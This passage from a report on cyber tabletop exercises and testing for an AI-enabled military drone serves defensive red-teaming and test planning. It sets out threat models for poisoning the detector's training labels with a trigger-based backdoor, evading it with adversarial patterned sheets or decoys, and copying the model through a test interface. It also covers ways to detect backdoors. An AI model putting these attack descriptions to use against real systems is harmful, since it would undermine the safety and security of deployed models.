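Finally, several people should score each attack separately before they discuss it. Under the guide's procedure, one leader proposes a number and the others accept or change it, so the discussion starts from the leader's number. Suppose that three members of the opposing team score the likelihood of M5A1V1 as 1, 2 and 4. The person who chose 4 may have assumed that the enemy already has a copy of the model, and so was scoring M5A1V3 instead. A group that began with the leader's 2 might never have discovered this. The notetaker should keep the original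 scores as well as the agreed one, because a 2 that everyone chose independently deserves more confidence than a 2 reached by compromise.

All these scores also need a date, because a likelihood score can become outdated even if nobody invents a new technique and the weapon stays the same. Half of the likelihood rating is the attacker's cost, which AI tools can lower by doing work that would otherwise take a skilled team.

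AI agents will affect some likelihood scores more than others. An agent could plausibly do much of the programming needed to train a surrogate and search for a pattern. If that cut the work on the patterned sheet from two months to two weeks, the cost rating would fall from moderate to low and the likelihood score of M5A1V1 would rise from 2 to 3. Recruiting a labeler would take about as long as before, so the poisoning attack might stay at 2. A program therefore has to record which part of each attack's cost is computer work and review those rows first, instead of adding a point to every old score.

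## What participants need to know about machine learning

To score the patterned sheet, someone has to judge whether a pattern designed to fool one model would also fool another. If a program follows the staffing advice in the Department of War's guide, its exercise may not include anyone who can make that judgment.

### Who is missing from the rosters

The Department of War suggests that the operational team include operators, maintainers, engineers, safety and logistics experts, and specialists in subsystems such as radar and satellite links. Statisticians who know how to design experiments are optional. For the opposing team, it suggests mostly cyber specialists, with some electronic warfare testers and academics who have cyber qualifications. None of the lists includes machine learning engineers, data engineers or people who study attacks on models.

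The table shows who comes closest for each of the three attacks.

| Attack | Closest person on the lists | What that person may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Supply-chain specialist | Whether a detector would learn a backdoor from 500 altered images |
| Evasion | Electronic warfare tester | Whether a pattern designed on a surrogate would fool the real model |
| Extraction | Penetration tester | How close a copy 20,000 answers would produce |

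The lists are only suggestions. The department also tells control teams to let the weapon's technology and architecture determine what cyber expertise they need, and to aim for a diverse team rather than a large one. A control team that follows this advice will look for a machine learning specialist once it knows that the drone carries a model, but a team that recruits from the lists probably won't.

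### Official training and job descriptions

The department recommends that key staff take its Warfighting Acquisition University's virtual workshop on the cyber tabletop, CYB 5630V. NICCS describes a workshop on the same method, probably this course or an earlier version of it. There, students learn to think like a hacker, map an attack surface, play through a wargame and brief leaders on the risks, but the description doesn't mention AI.

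The Department of War's *Cyber Workforce Framework* lists 74 cyber work roles, including the missing specialist, whom it calls an AI test and evaluation specialist. According to the Department of Defense's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist*, people in this role test AI tools against adversarial attacks in realistic operating conditions. They need to understand machine learning theory, threats to AI, networks and the principles of cybersecurity, and they should be able to explain AI to others. These skills make them very well suited to an exercise's opposing team.

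Slides from AFCEA (2026), a professional association for military communications and cyber specialists, still listed the job in April as role 672, one of 11 data and AI roles. The others include AI and machine learning specialist and data steward. A control team can use these titles when it asks other organizations for help, although they may not have anyone available.

Congress has also ordered the department to add AI-related challenges to its cybersecurity training for troops and civilian employees. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, gives it one year to do so, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* calls this training mandatory, so it should reach most tabletop participants. But a course for the whole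 workforce is unlikely to teach anyone to judge whether a pattern will transfer between models.

A separate section of the act requires an AI security policy that covers model tampering, model extraction and supply-chain attacks (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*). MeriTalk reported that the policy must require training so that staff can identify and reduce weaknesses specific to AI. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* gives the deadline as 180 days, which fell in mid-June 2026.

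### How well practitioners understand these attacks

People can work in machine learning or security for years without learning much about attacks on models. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed the people responsible for building models and for security at 28 organizations. Only five organizations said they had a working knowledge of such attacks. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer about their defenses, 22 lacked the right tools. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning toolkits already resisted these attacks, perhaps because large companies had published the toolkits.

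When the researchers asked which attack would hurt most, 10 organizations chose poisoning and none chose a physical attack like the patterned sheet. They may have ranked physical attacks low because they had no cars or drones. A weapons program would have more reason to worry about them.

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people who worked on AI products at European start-ups. Most had studied machine learning, and just under half had studied security. They often confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems, and might go from evasion to cryptographic keys in a single sentence. But they thought of a model as one part of a longer workflow, whereas researchers usually study it in isolation. Thinking about the workflow would be useful in a tabletop exercise, where participants follow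 data through a whole mission.

Some of the same researchers then surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022). Of these, 82 percent reported knowledge of machine learning, 35 percent of security and 29 percent of attacks on machine learning. Those who considered poisoning or evasion irrelevant most often said that an attacker couldn't access the data. This may be true of a company with closed systems, but at Mordor the enemy controls the scene in front of the camera. In five replies, practitioners dismissed evasion by referring to the training data, which evasion doesn't alter.

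As a check, the researchers also included in the survey an attack they had made up, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it. So a participant who worries about attacks on models doesn't necessarily understand them.

One respondent reported that labelers at a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged their work, which harmed the models. An opposing team could mention this case if somebody calls the drone's dishonest labeler far-fetched, though the only source is this anonymous reply.

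There is little newer evidence. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on models, while a machine learning background made no statistically significant difference. But the researchers ran six such tests on 12 people, and the results for security would not remain statistically significant after a standard correction for that many tests. Ten of the 12 had also worked with machine learning, which left only two people for comparison.

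These studies mostly recorded what people said about their own knowledge and concerns. None was designed to measure whether specialists judge how feasible an attack is more accurately than generalists, which would be the most useful thing for a control team to know.

### The least each person has to know

Participants need to know enough about machine learning to answer questions about their own part of the mission, but hardly any of them need the mathematics. The minimum for the drone might look like this.

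| Role | What to know | Question this person can then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operators and maintainers | A missed launcher produces no warning, a high score can be wrong, and the model doesn't learn during the flight | What would we do if the alert never came? |
| Engineers | Where the images, labels, pretrained parts and updates come from, and who can change them | Could the enemy reach what this attack requires? |
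| Opposing team | When each attack happens, what the enemy must know and control, and how the drone differs from the systems in published tests | What would have to be true for this to work here? |
| Control team | How average and worst-case errors differ, and whether errors tend to occur together | Is this score an estimate or a guess? |
| Notetakers | What a percentage refers to, and which assumptions could change a score | What did the speaker take for granted? |

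Operators may expect the model to improve after a correction, as a new crew member would. An operator who believes this might say that the drone would miss the launcher once and then find it on the next pass. The other participants would probably accept the answer, and the mission impact score would be too low.

Engineers need to recognize which questions about the data they can't answer and name someone who can.

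The opposing team needs to know the most about machine learning. For the patterned sheet, the team should be able to say that the enemy controls the launcher's appearance, has the public images and the university's network, and doesn't know the model's parameters or the camera's resolution.

The Department of War says notetakers need some knowledge of computers and cybersecurity. When an exercise involves attacks on a model, they also need to be wary of percentages. Suppose a specialist says that the sheet "works 60 percent of the time", and the notetaker records only that. The figure could describe a single pass or the convoy's whole stay, and it could include launchers that the model would have missed anyway. The notetaker should stop the discussion and ask what the 60 percent refers to, which model it applies to, and what would happen without the sheet.

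### A half-day briefing

The best time for a primer is the kickoff, when everyone is already together. Ideally, the kickoff takes place two to four weeks before the main exercise, so participants have time to research any questions they couldn't answer. The following plan takes four hours.

| Time | Session | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 8:30–9:00 | How the drone's model learns, and what the operator sees when it succeeds or fails | A developer and an operator |
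| 9:00–9:35 | Poisoning, evasion and extraction, with one example of each | A specialist in attacks on models |
| 9:35–10:10 | How to read the model's test results | A tester |
| 10:10–10:25 | Break | |
| 10:25–11:25 | Exercise with five attack cards | The facilitator |
| 11:25–12:00 | Separate discussions for each role | The team leaders |
| 12:00–12:30 | Open questions, each with a name and a deadline | The control team's leader |

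Each card describes an attack on the drone in one sentence:

1. A labeler deletes the boxes around marked vehicles.
2. The enemy covers the launcher with a patterned sheet.
3. The enemy copies the model through the test interface.
4. An intruder raises the threshold for alerts.
5. A pattern in the training images deletes the model.

The fifth card is based on the made-up attack in the survey by Grosse and colleagues. Participants work alone for 10 minutes and write down when the attacker acts, what the attacker has to reach, and what the operator would see. The group then spends 10 minutes on each card.

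The facilitator can see from the written answers what participants have misunderstood. Someone who rejects the sheet because outsiders can't reach the training data has confused evasion with poisoning. Someone who thinks the intruder has to understand machine learning to raise the threshold has overestimated the difficulty of an ordinary attack.

The fifth attack can't work as written, because training only adjusts the model's parameters and a pattern in an image can't make it delete anything. A penetration tester may object that a malformed image file could exploit a bug in the program that opens it. That would be a real attack, but it wouldn't depend on what the model learns. The card is worth spending 10 minutes on because the group needs expertise in both machine learning and security to sort this out.

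Some evidence supports teaching this subject through exercises. Kakkad and colleagues gave 15 students two computer exercises of 15 minutes each. In the harder one, students sent a bakery's chatbot misleading messages until it mistook one product for another. Only 53 percent thought they had enough time, and those who wanted more suggested an average of 30 minutes. Afterwards, more students saw a connection between machine learning and security. However, the study relied on the students' opinions, and they were volunteers who already liked security, so maintainers who are required to attend may be harder to convince.

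The control team can check whether the briefing worked by handing out two new cards on the first day of the main exercise. If many participants still confuse the attacks, the facilitator should explain each one again before the group discusses it.

### Generalists or specialists?

The case for relying on cyber generalists is that many attackers need to break in before they can do anything to a model. The National Academies call strong cyber defense the first line of defense against many, and probably most, attacks on AI. They also found that researchers have studied attacks that require free access to a model, which an enemy is unlikely to get if the Air Force protects its systems in the usual ways. People who know how to steal a tester's password or recruit an insider can already describe much of what happens in the poisoning and extraction attacks on the drone. They may also think of simple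 attacks, such as raising the threshold, that a machine learning researcher would overlook.

But the National Academies recognize that some attacks, such as camouflage, don't require breaking into a system. A penetration tester has no particular advantage in judging attacks that use the patterned sheet or the decoys.

The National Academies may overestimate how much ordinary security can do. They recommend zero trust, an approach in which users, devices and programs must continually prove who or what they are, and say that applying it throughout an AI system's life covers "much, if not all" of the attack surface. But confirming that an image came from the drone's camera doesn't reveal that the launcher in it is under a patterned sheet.

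Generalists could underestimate or overestimate an attack's feasibility. They might dismiss an attack because nobody outside the program can reach the data, as many practitioners did in the 2022 survey. They might also trust a success rate from a paper, although published attacks mostly failed against commercial cars.

Specialists make mistakes too. They produced both the published success rates and the printed patches that failed in the California desert. Someone who has attacked models only on a computer may overrate the sheet. For evasion, the control team should look for someone who has tested printed patterns outdoors, though that person may know little about poisoning.

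A sensible compromise is to put one or two specialists on an opposing team of four to eight people and give everyone else the half-day briefing. The National Academies recommend research on two kinds of enemy, one that breaks into computers and one that relies on camouflage and deception. The opposing team could divide its preparation the same way, with cyber specialists leading on the computer attacks and machine learning specialists leading on camouflage and deception. Each group should criticize the other's attacks before the exercise.

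The specialists don't have to attend the whole exercise. If a specialist has limited time, the Department of War advises presenting the relevant attacks while that person is present. At 20 minutes each, 12 attacks on the model would take four hours, or one afternoon. The specialist would still have to help prepare the attacks and attend the working meetings where the group decides the scores.

The drone's machine learning engineers should also take part, but they can't replace an outside specialist. They know the model best, but they also have the most reason to defend it. The department already warns about engineers who insist that their design is invulnerable, and few other participants could challenge such a claim about a model.

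A single outside specialist has similar power. If the specialist says the sheet has a 10 percent chance of working, the others may simply write that down. They should ask what test the figure comes from and how that test differed from the flight over Mordor. Even an operator who doesn't know how the pattern was designed can then point out that the drone flies much higher.

If the program can't find a specialist in time, it should still discuss the attacks, because operators can judge the effect on the mission. The analysts can give each attack's likelihood as a wide range and ask an outside expert to review those rows between the working meetings.

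### Can a language model supply the missing expertise?

*Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (Hays and White, 2024) proposed using language models to write scenarios, run exercises and suggest improvements. The proposal was meant for companies that practice responding to incidents such as ransomware, often with an outside firm that charges $30,000 to $50,000. With a language model, a single engineer could hold a small exercise every week. The examples used ChatGPT, and today's models are much more capable.

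A language model could help considerably during preparation. It can explain a technique to an operator, suggest attacks that the opposing team has missed, or point out that a draft row confuses evasion with poisoning. An opposing team without a specialist would probably produce better attacks with this help. The program would need a model approved for the exercise's classification level, since the questions alone could reveal a weakness in the drone.

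Feasibility is harder to judge. A language model may give a better account of the published experiments than any participant could, but those experiments are a poor guide to a particular weapon. Unless somebody supplies the camera's resolution, the flight height and the detector's design, the model's estimate will rest on assumptions about them, just as the participants' estimates do.

In one of their examples, Hays and White had the language model play people who weren't in the room, such as the human resources staff. That is reasonable in a training exercise, where an invented answer lets the scenario continue. In a cyber tabletop, a language model playing the absent data manager might generate the answer that the contractor returns only labels, not images. If the notetaker recorded this as a fact, the analysts could give the poisoning attack too low a likelihood score. Answers about the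 actual system have to come from people or documents, and notetakers should mark anything from a language model as an assumption.

A program can also test a language model before trusting its estimates. The program could describe attacks that testers have already tried on similar systems, leave out the results, and ask how likely each attack was to have worked. The same test would be just as useful for the human specialists.

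## From ranked risks to hands-on tests

By the third working meeting, the analysts have a score for each attack on the drone and a list of doubts about those scores. They now have to recommend what the program should do.

### Four kinds of recommendation

The Department of War sorts recommendations into four categories. A program can test an attack to find out how serious the risk is, mitigate the risk with a specific fix, or analyze it further to decide which course to take. It can also accept or hold a risk that is low, unknown or impossible to reduce. In the department's USSS-A example, the unit accepts the risk that fake emails or websites could trick operators into revealing their passwords. It protects the drones against false GPS signals and studies whether an attacker could move from the onboard computer to the navigation system.

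Accepting an unknown risk calls for some caution because, when the attack involves a model, "unknown" may only mean that nobody in the room could judge the risk. The analysts should leave such a risk open until a fixed date and name someone to investigate it.

The drone program might make these recommendations, which are illustrative, like all the figures for the drone below.

| Attack | Recommendation | Reason |
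|---|---|---|
| M4A1V1: poisoning, nobody notices | Test | Experiments disagree about whether a few hundred images can poison a detector |
| M4A1V2: poisoning, report after an hour | Mitigate | The unit can plan to hide the boxes and add a second person to search the video |
| M4A2V1: break-in at the training computers | Analyze further | The engineers don't know who could change a training run unnoticed |
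| M5A1V1: sheet designed with public materials | Test | The impact score is 2 or 5, depending on how the model behaves over repeated passes |
| M5A1V2: plain tarpaulin | Test | It scores 4 for likelihood and is very cheap to try |
| M5A1V3: sheet designed on a copy | Hold | The flights for M5A1V1 can include an even stronger sheet |
| M5A2V1: patterned decoys | Mitigate | The ground system can combine repeated alerts from the same spot |
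| M8A1V1: copy through the test interface | Test | Two weeks are enough to find out whether anyone reacts |
| M8A1V2: copy from a captured drone | Analyze further | Anti-tamper specialists need to establish what survives a crash |

The access rows need recommendations too. The program might accept M1A3V1, the recovery of a lost drone, because some drones will crash where nobody can retrieve them.

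A fix can create a new problem. For example, if the ground system combines alerts from the same spot, the enemy could park a real launcher among the decoys, and the operator would get no new alert. The Department of War requires testers to check that fixes work and don't introduce exploitable weaknesses, so a decision to mitigate a risk usually leads to a test as well.

### Turning "test" into a test

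A tester needs to know what to vary, what to measure and which result would change the score, so an entry that reads "test the sheet" isn't much use. The Department of War suggests looking for tests that a team can easily run in a laboratory, and trying the worst case if an attack has many variants.

| Attack | What testers vary | What they measure | Results that would change a score |
|---|---|---|---|
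| Sheets and tarpaulin | No cover, tarpaulin, sheet designed with public materials, sheet designed on the real model | Whether the launcher gets a box on each of six passes | Impact is 5 if the launcher often gets no box at all, and about 2 if that is rare |
| Poisoning | Number of altered images: 0, 100, 500 or 2,000 | Share of marked and unmarked launchers that each model misses | With a labeler in place, likelihood falls from 3 to 2 if the backdoor rarely works and rises to 4 if it nearly always does |
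| Copying | Speed of submission; whether the interface returns scores | Images submitted before anyone reacts; agreement between the copy and the real model | Likelihood falls from 4 to 3 if the contractor stops the copying early and rises to 5 if nobody reacts and the copy is close |

In the first test, each trial is a whole visit by the convoy. Testers cover a launcher with the sheet, the drone passes over it six times in 90 minutes, and the testers then remove the sheet and start again. Suppose the sheet lowers detection to 40 percent per pass. If the passes are independent, the launcher should escape detection on all six in about one visit out of 20. If the passes all succeed or fail together, it should escape in 12 out of 20. Twenty visits are therefore enough to tell the two cases apart.

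Twenty visits are too few for a precise estimate. If the launcher escapes once, the true chance of finding it could plausibly be anywhere from 75 percent to over 99 percent, which covers impact scores from 1 to 3. If it escapes 12 times, the range is 19 to 64 percent, which corresponds to a score of 4 or 5.

Twenty visits with each of the four covers would take 120 hours of filming. Parking four launchers at the site together would cut this to 30 hours and expose all the covers to the same light and weather. The testers should rotate the covers among the parking spots in case one spot is easier to see. If they use mock-ups, they must first check that the model recognizes an uncovered mock-up as reliably as a real launcher.

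The sheet designed on the real model is the worst case. If it fails from the air, a sheet designed on a copy will probably fail too, and the program can lower the score of M5A1V3 without building a copy. If it works, the program needs to know how closely an enemy's copy could match the real model.

The poisoning test takes place on isolated computers so that no poisoned model can reach a real drone. Training on the same images can produce a different model each time, according to the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (DoD Manual 5000.101, 2024). The testers should therefore train several models for each number of altered images.

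The test result can change the likelihood score only if the control team assumes that the labeler is already in place. If the team instead assumes that the enemy has a 20 percent chance of recruiting a labeler, and the triangle works from the air 80 percent of the time, the attack has at most a 16 percent chance of success, however well the backdoor takes hold, and the score stays at 2.

The contractor's managers have to agree to the copying test in advance, but the staff who watch the interface shouldn't know about it. Some programs may find that their contracts don't allow such a test. In its manual, the Department of War tells programs to require government access to suppliers' facilities, development environments and cloud infrastructure, which is much easier to arrange before signing the contract.

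### How many trials are enough?

Testing the drone's signature check might take only a few attempts. If the drone rejects one altered model file, it will probably reject the next, because it applies the same rule to both. The model has no such rule for recognizing launchers, so it may find one at noon and miss it an hour later, when the shadows have moved.

Success in a small number of trials is therefore weak evidence. Suppose the model finds the launcher in all of 30 independent trials. The highest failure rate $p$ still compatible with this result, at 95 percent confidence, is the rate at which 30 successes in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time:

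$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05 \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

The true failure rate could be nearly 10 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of trials.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Flight tests can realistically show that an attack isn't disastrous, but they can rarely show that it is harmless. On the drone program's scale, an impact score of 5 means that the unit finds the launcher less than half the time, so five successful visits in a row are enough to rule that score out. A score of 1 requires a success rate of at least 98 percent, and showing that would take 149 visits without a miss, or about 220 hours of filming.

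The trials also have to be independent. A camera may record 30 images of the launcher in one second, but they are nearly identical and amount to little more than one trial. Running the same image through the model 30 times adds nothing if the model always gives the same answer for it.

The calculation also applies only to the mix of conditions that the testers tried, but an enemy will look for the worst one. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since four covers, four viewing angles, three kinds of light and two kinds of weather already make 96. The Department of Defense mentions combinatorial testing as one way to cover them systematically. A well-chosen set of 16 combinations can include every possible pair of conditions, such as the tarpaulin in low sun or the patterned sheet in haze, but it could still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

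### Looking for a backdoor without its trigger

Running more trials won't reveal a backdoor if its trigger never appears in them. To find such a backdoor, the program has to examine the training data and the model itself.

As a simple check on the data, the developers can compute a digital fingerprint of each image before sending it to the labeling contractor. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single pixel. When the images come back, the developers compute the codes again and compare them. This would expose all 500 of the labeler's triangles, even if nobody knew what the trigger looked like. The comparison wouldn't help if the labeler left the images alone and deleted only the boxes around vehicles that already shared some feature, such as a spare tire on the roof. To catch that, someone else has to relabel part of the collection.

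According to the Department of War's manual, specialists may examine the system for malicious code, backdoors and signs of earlier intrusions before a cyber test. Reading the drone's code would not reveal the triangle, however, because this backdoor exists only in the model's parameters. The department also describes threat hunting, which can include feeding a system large numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to set off a hidden trigger.

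A similar search could work on the model. Testers could digitally add 1,000 different marks to pictures of 200 vehicles and look for any mark that makes the boxes disappear. At 50 images a second, a computer would process the resulting 200,000 images in little more than an hour. If the search finds nothing, it rules out only those marks and perhaps similar ones.

The poisoning test produces some models with a known backdoor and some without, so analysts can check these methods by trying to tell the models apart without knowing which is which. If they can't identify the poisoned ones, a clean result for the drone's real model is little evidence that it has no backdoor. Even if they can, the methods might miss a real backdoor that works differently from the ones the testers planted.

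### Developmental testing

Most of these tests belong in developmental testing, while there is still time to change the design. DoW Manual 5000.103 includes a type of test for checking the results of a mission-based cyber risk assessment. Testers attack the suspected weaknesses in a safe environment and measure how the system performs. They work independently of the developers and may use contractors' laboratories, digital replicas or cyber ranges. After the developers fix a problem, the testers test again.

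The Department of War says the risk assessment should "inform, and not limit" later testing. Testers must check the tabletop's findings and look for further vulnerabilities, and they must not leave out a component because they expect it to fail. This offers some protection against attacks that the participants overlooked or scored too low.

Testers can skip a step by using a white card, an instruction to assume that something has already happened. For the poisoning attack, a card might state that the labeler already works for the enemy, so testers don't have to try to bribe one. The department requires test reports to mention white cards. Analysts should check for them before revising a likelihood score, since a test that starts with the labeler already recruited provides no evidence about how hard recruitment is.

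The manual also calls for AI experts in the cyber working group, where appropriate. A control team that has trouble finding a machine learning specialist could ask that group first.

The patterned sheet is harder to assign to a test. The manual's list of attacks on AI doesn't name evasion, which has to fit under "other attacks", and a cyber test team might reasonably think that filming trucks is somebody else's job. The manual allows testers to combine cyber tests with other kinds, so the program could put the sheets out during flights it already needs for testing the camera.

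### Operational testing

Operational testers test whether a unit can carry out its mission with the weapon under realistic conditions. Their cyber tests have two main parts. In a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, they look for weaknesses with help from the people who run the system. In an adversarial assessment, they act as the enemy while the unit tries to complete its mission.

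For the drone, the cooperative assessment could cover the maintenance laptop, the alert threshold and the protection of the stored model. During the adversarial assessment, a unit might watch a mock camp for 24 hours without knowing whether the testers will use a sheet, decoys or an ordinary intrusion. This can show how operators react when they aren't expecting a particular attack, which none of the earlier tests does well. But a 24-hour mission is only one trial of the unit's response, so the program still needs the repeated flights.

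The *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025) from OPTEVFOR, the Navy's operational test force, says that tabletops are not operational tests and that programs should not hold them in place of real testing. If a design is too incomplete to test, however, testers can ask the program to hold a tabletop and can take part in it. A tabletop that is relevant to operations may also reduce the operational testing required. This saves money, but an attack that was scored too low could then go untested twice.

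### What the rules require for AI

DoD Manual 5000.101 goes further than the cyber manual. It says live fire testing, which checks whether a weapon survives attack and destroys its targets, must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Testers must also consider the larger attack surface created by the data, the model and the sensors. A program should check whether the live fire rules apply to its weapon.

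The Department of Defense defines evasion as a deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system, which covers the patterned sheet whether or not anyone considers it a cyberattack. Poisoning includes manipulating validation and test data as well as training data, so it also covers a labeler who deletes boxes from the test images. However, the manual defines extraction as using AI techniques to retrieve information from data, which isn't an attack on a model. Interrogation, defined as querying an AI system to obtain information, is closer to what the enemy does through the contractor's test interface. A program that wants a test of model copying should say so explicitly in its test plan.

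Several other requirements would help with the drone's tests:

- The program manager must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications.
- Testers need a separate set of test data that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never receive.
- They must consider whether compressing or converting the model for the drone's computer has changed its behavior, so results from the developers' version may not be enough.
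- Test plans must account for accidental and malicious poisoning.

The manual doesn't specify how many trials a test needs or how well a model must withstand an attack. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until testing procedures for them mature. The manual covers the drone's model because it learned from labeled images, but would not cover a language model that summarizes intercepted messages.

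These rules were still current in July 2026, when the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, included DoD Manual 5000.101 with no amendments, along with the cyber manual and a separate manual on survivability and lethality testing. Some related guidance is older. OPTEVFOR's handbook describes six sequential phases from a 2020 guidebook, four developmental and two operational, whereas the 2026 cyber manual presents developmental testing as a repeating cycle of planning, preparation, testing, evaluation and reporting.

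A rule requiring evasion tests is of limited use if few people can run them. DARPA's SABER program is meant to help by building and equipping a red team, a group that attacks systems with their owners' permission, to assess AI on the battlefield. It is unclear whether SABER has published any results. Flight tests against a real detector would be especially useful to tabletop participants.

### How accurate are the rankings?

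The Department of War calls the tabletop "highly effective" for deciding what cyber tests should cover, but the guide doesn't compare tabletop rankings with later test results. Its USB drive example shows that a tabletop can reveal an overlooked threat, but not how often tabletops do so or how many threats they miss. Participants fill in a survey on the last day, before any testing has been done.

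The Institute for Defense Analyses reviewed the department's risk assessment methods in 2017 and 2020. The department hasn't released either review publicly because some of the methods have restricted distribution. According to the guide, the reviews describe the methods and help programs choose between them. That is a different task from checking whether the methods' rankings were right.

The department is well placed to make that check because its programs keep an analysis table from each tabletop, and its manual requires them to test the findings and record the deficiencies in a database. The detailed findings are usually classified, so outsiders may never see such a comparison even if someone has made it. It is also unclear whether anyone has published an account of a tabletop on an AI-enabled weapon.

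A fair comparison would have to include attacks that the tabletop participants ranked low. Suppose they discuss 36 attacks and recommend 10 for testing, and 7 of the 10 work. The testers then pick 8 of the other 26 at random, and 2 of those work. If the same share of all 26 would work, the participants missed six or seven successful attacks, about as many as they found. Eight tests give only a rough estimate, but testing only the recommended attacks would not have revealed any of the misses.

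Programs could do this on a small scale by reserving one or two tests for attacks chosen at random from the lower part of the matrix. If several programs pooled their results, the department could find out whether the scores for attacks on models are less reliable than those for network intrusions. There is some reason to expect this, since opposing teams have much less experience attacking models.

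### When to repeat the exercise

The Department of War's manual lists changes that call for a new look at cyber risks, including software releases, new components, new attack techniques, and changes to the mission, the supply chain or the development environment. Retraining a model isn't on the list, although a retrained model would normally arrive in a software release.

When OPTEVFOR has tested a system before, it asks whether the program has made changes to correct the deficiencies, whether any changes have opened new attack paths, and whether new cyber threats have appeared. If all the answers are no, another test may be unnecessary. A retrained model could behave differently without prompting another test, because it reaches the drone by the same route as the old one. For an AI-enabled weapon, testers should also ask whether the model, or anything it learned from, has changed.

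A full tabletop after every update isn't feasible, because the drone gets a new model every three months and preparation, exercise and analysis take two to four months. The department suggests a one-day "mini" tabletop for quick assessments of newly found vulnerabilities and for small systems. The drone program could use that format for some changes and rely on tests alone for others.

| Change | What to repeat |
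|---|---|
| Retraining on the same images | Run the recorded flights through the new model; hold a tabletop only if the results get worse |
| New image source or labeling contractor | One-day tabletop on poisoning, and a new check of the data |
| New base model | One-day tabletop on evasion and extraction, and new flights with redesigned sheets |
| New mission, or a change in who watches the video | Full tabletop, because the mission impact scores may no longer apply |
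| New or cheaper attack technique | New likelihood scores for the attacks it affects |

Running old recordings through a new model takes little effort, but the results can mislead. The testers designed their sheet to exploit the old model, so the new one may find the launcher simply because it has different weaknesses, and an enemy could design a new sheet to exploit those. The tarpaulin recordings don't have this problem, because nobody designed the tarpaulin for a particular model.

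The model may get worse even if the program changes nothing, for example if snow covers Mordor and the training images show mostly dry ground. DoD Manual 5000.101 calls for timely detection of such drift and requires the program to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after the weapon enters service. For the drone, one trigger might be a month in which operators found more than 5 percent of vehicles by eye after the model had missed them, according to the unit's log.
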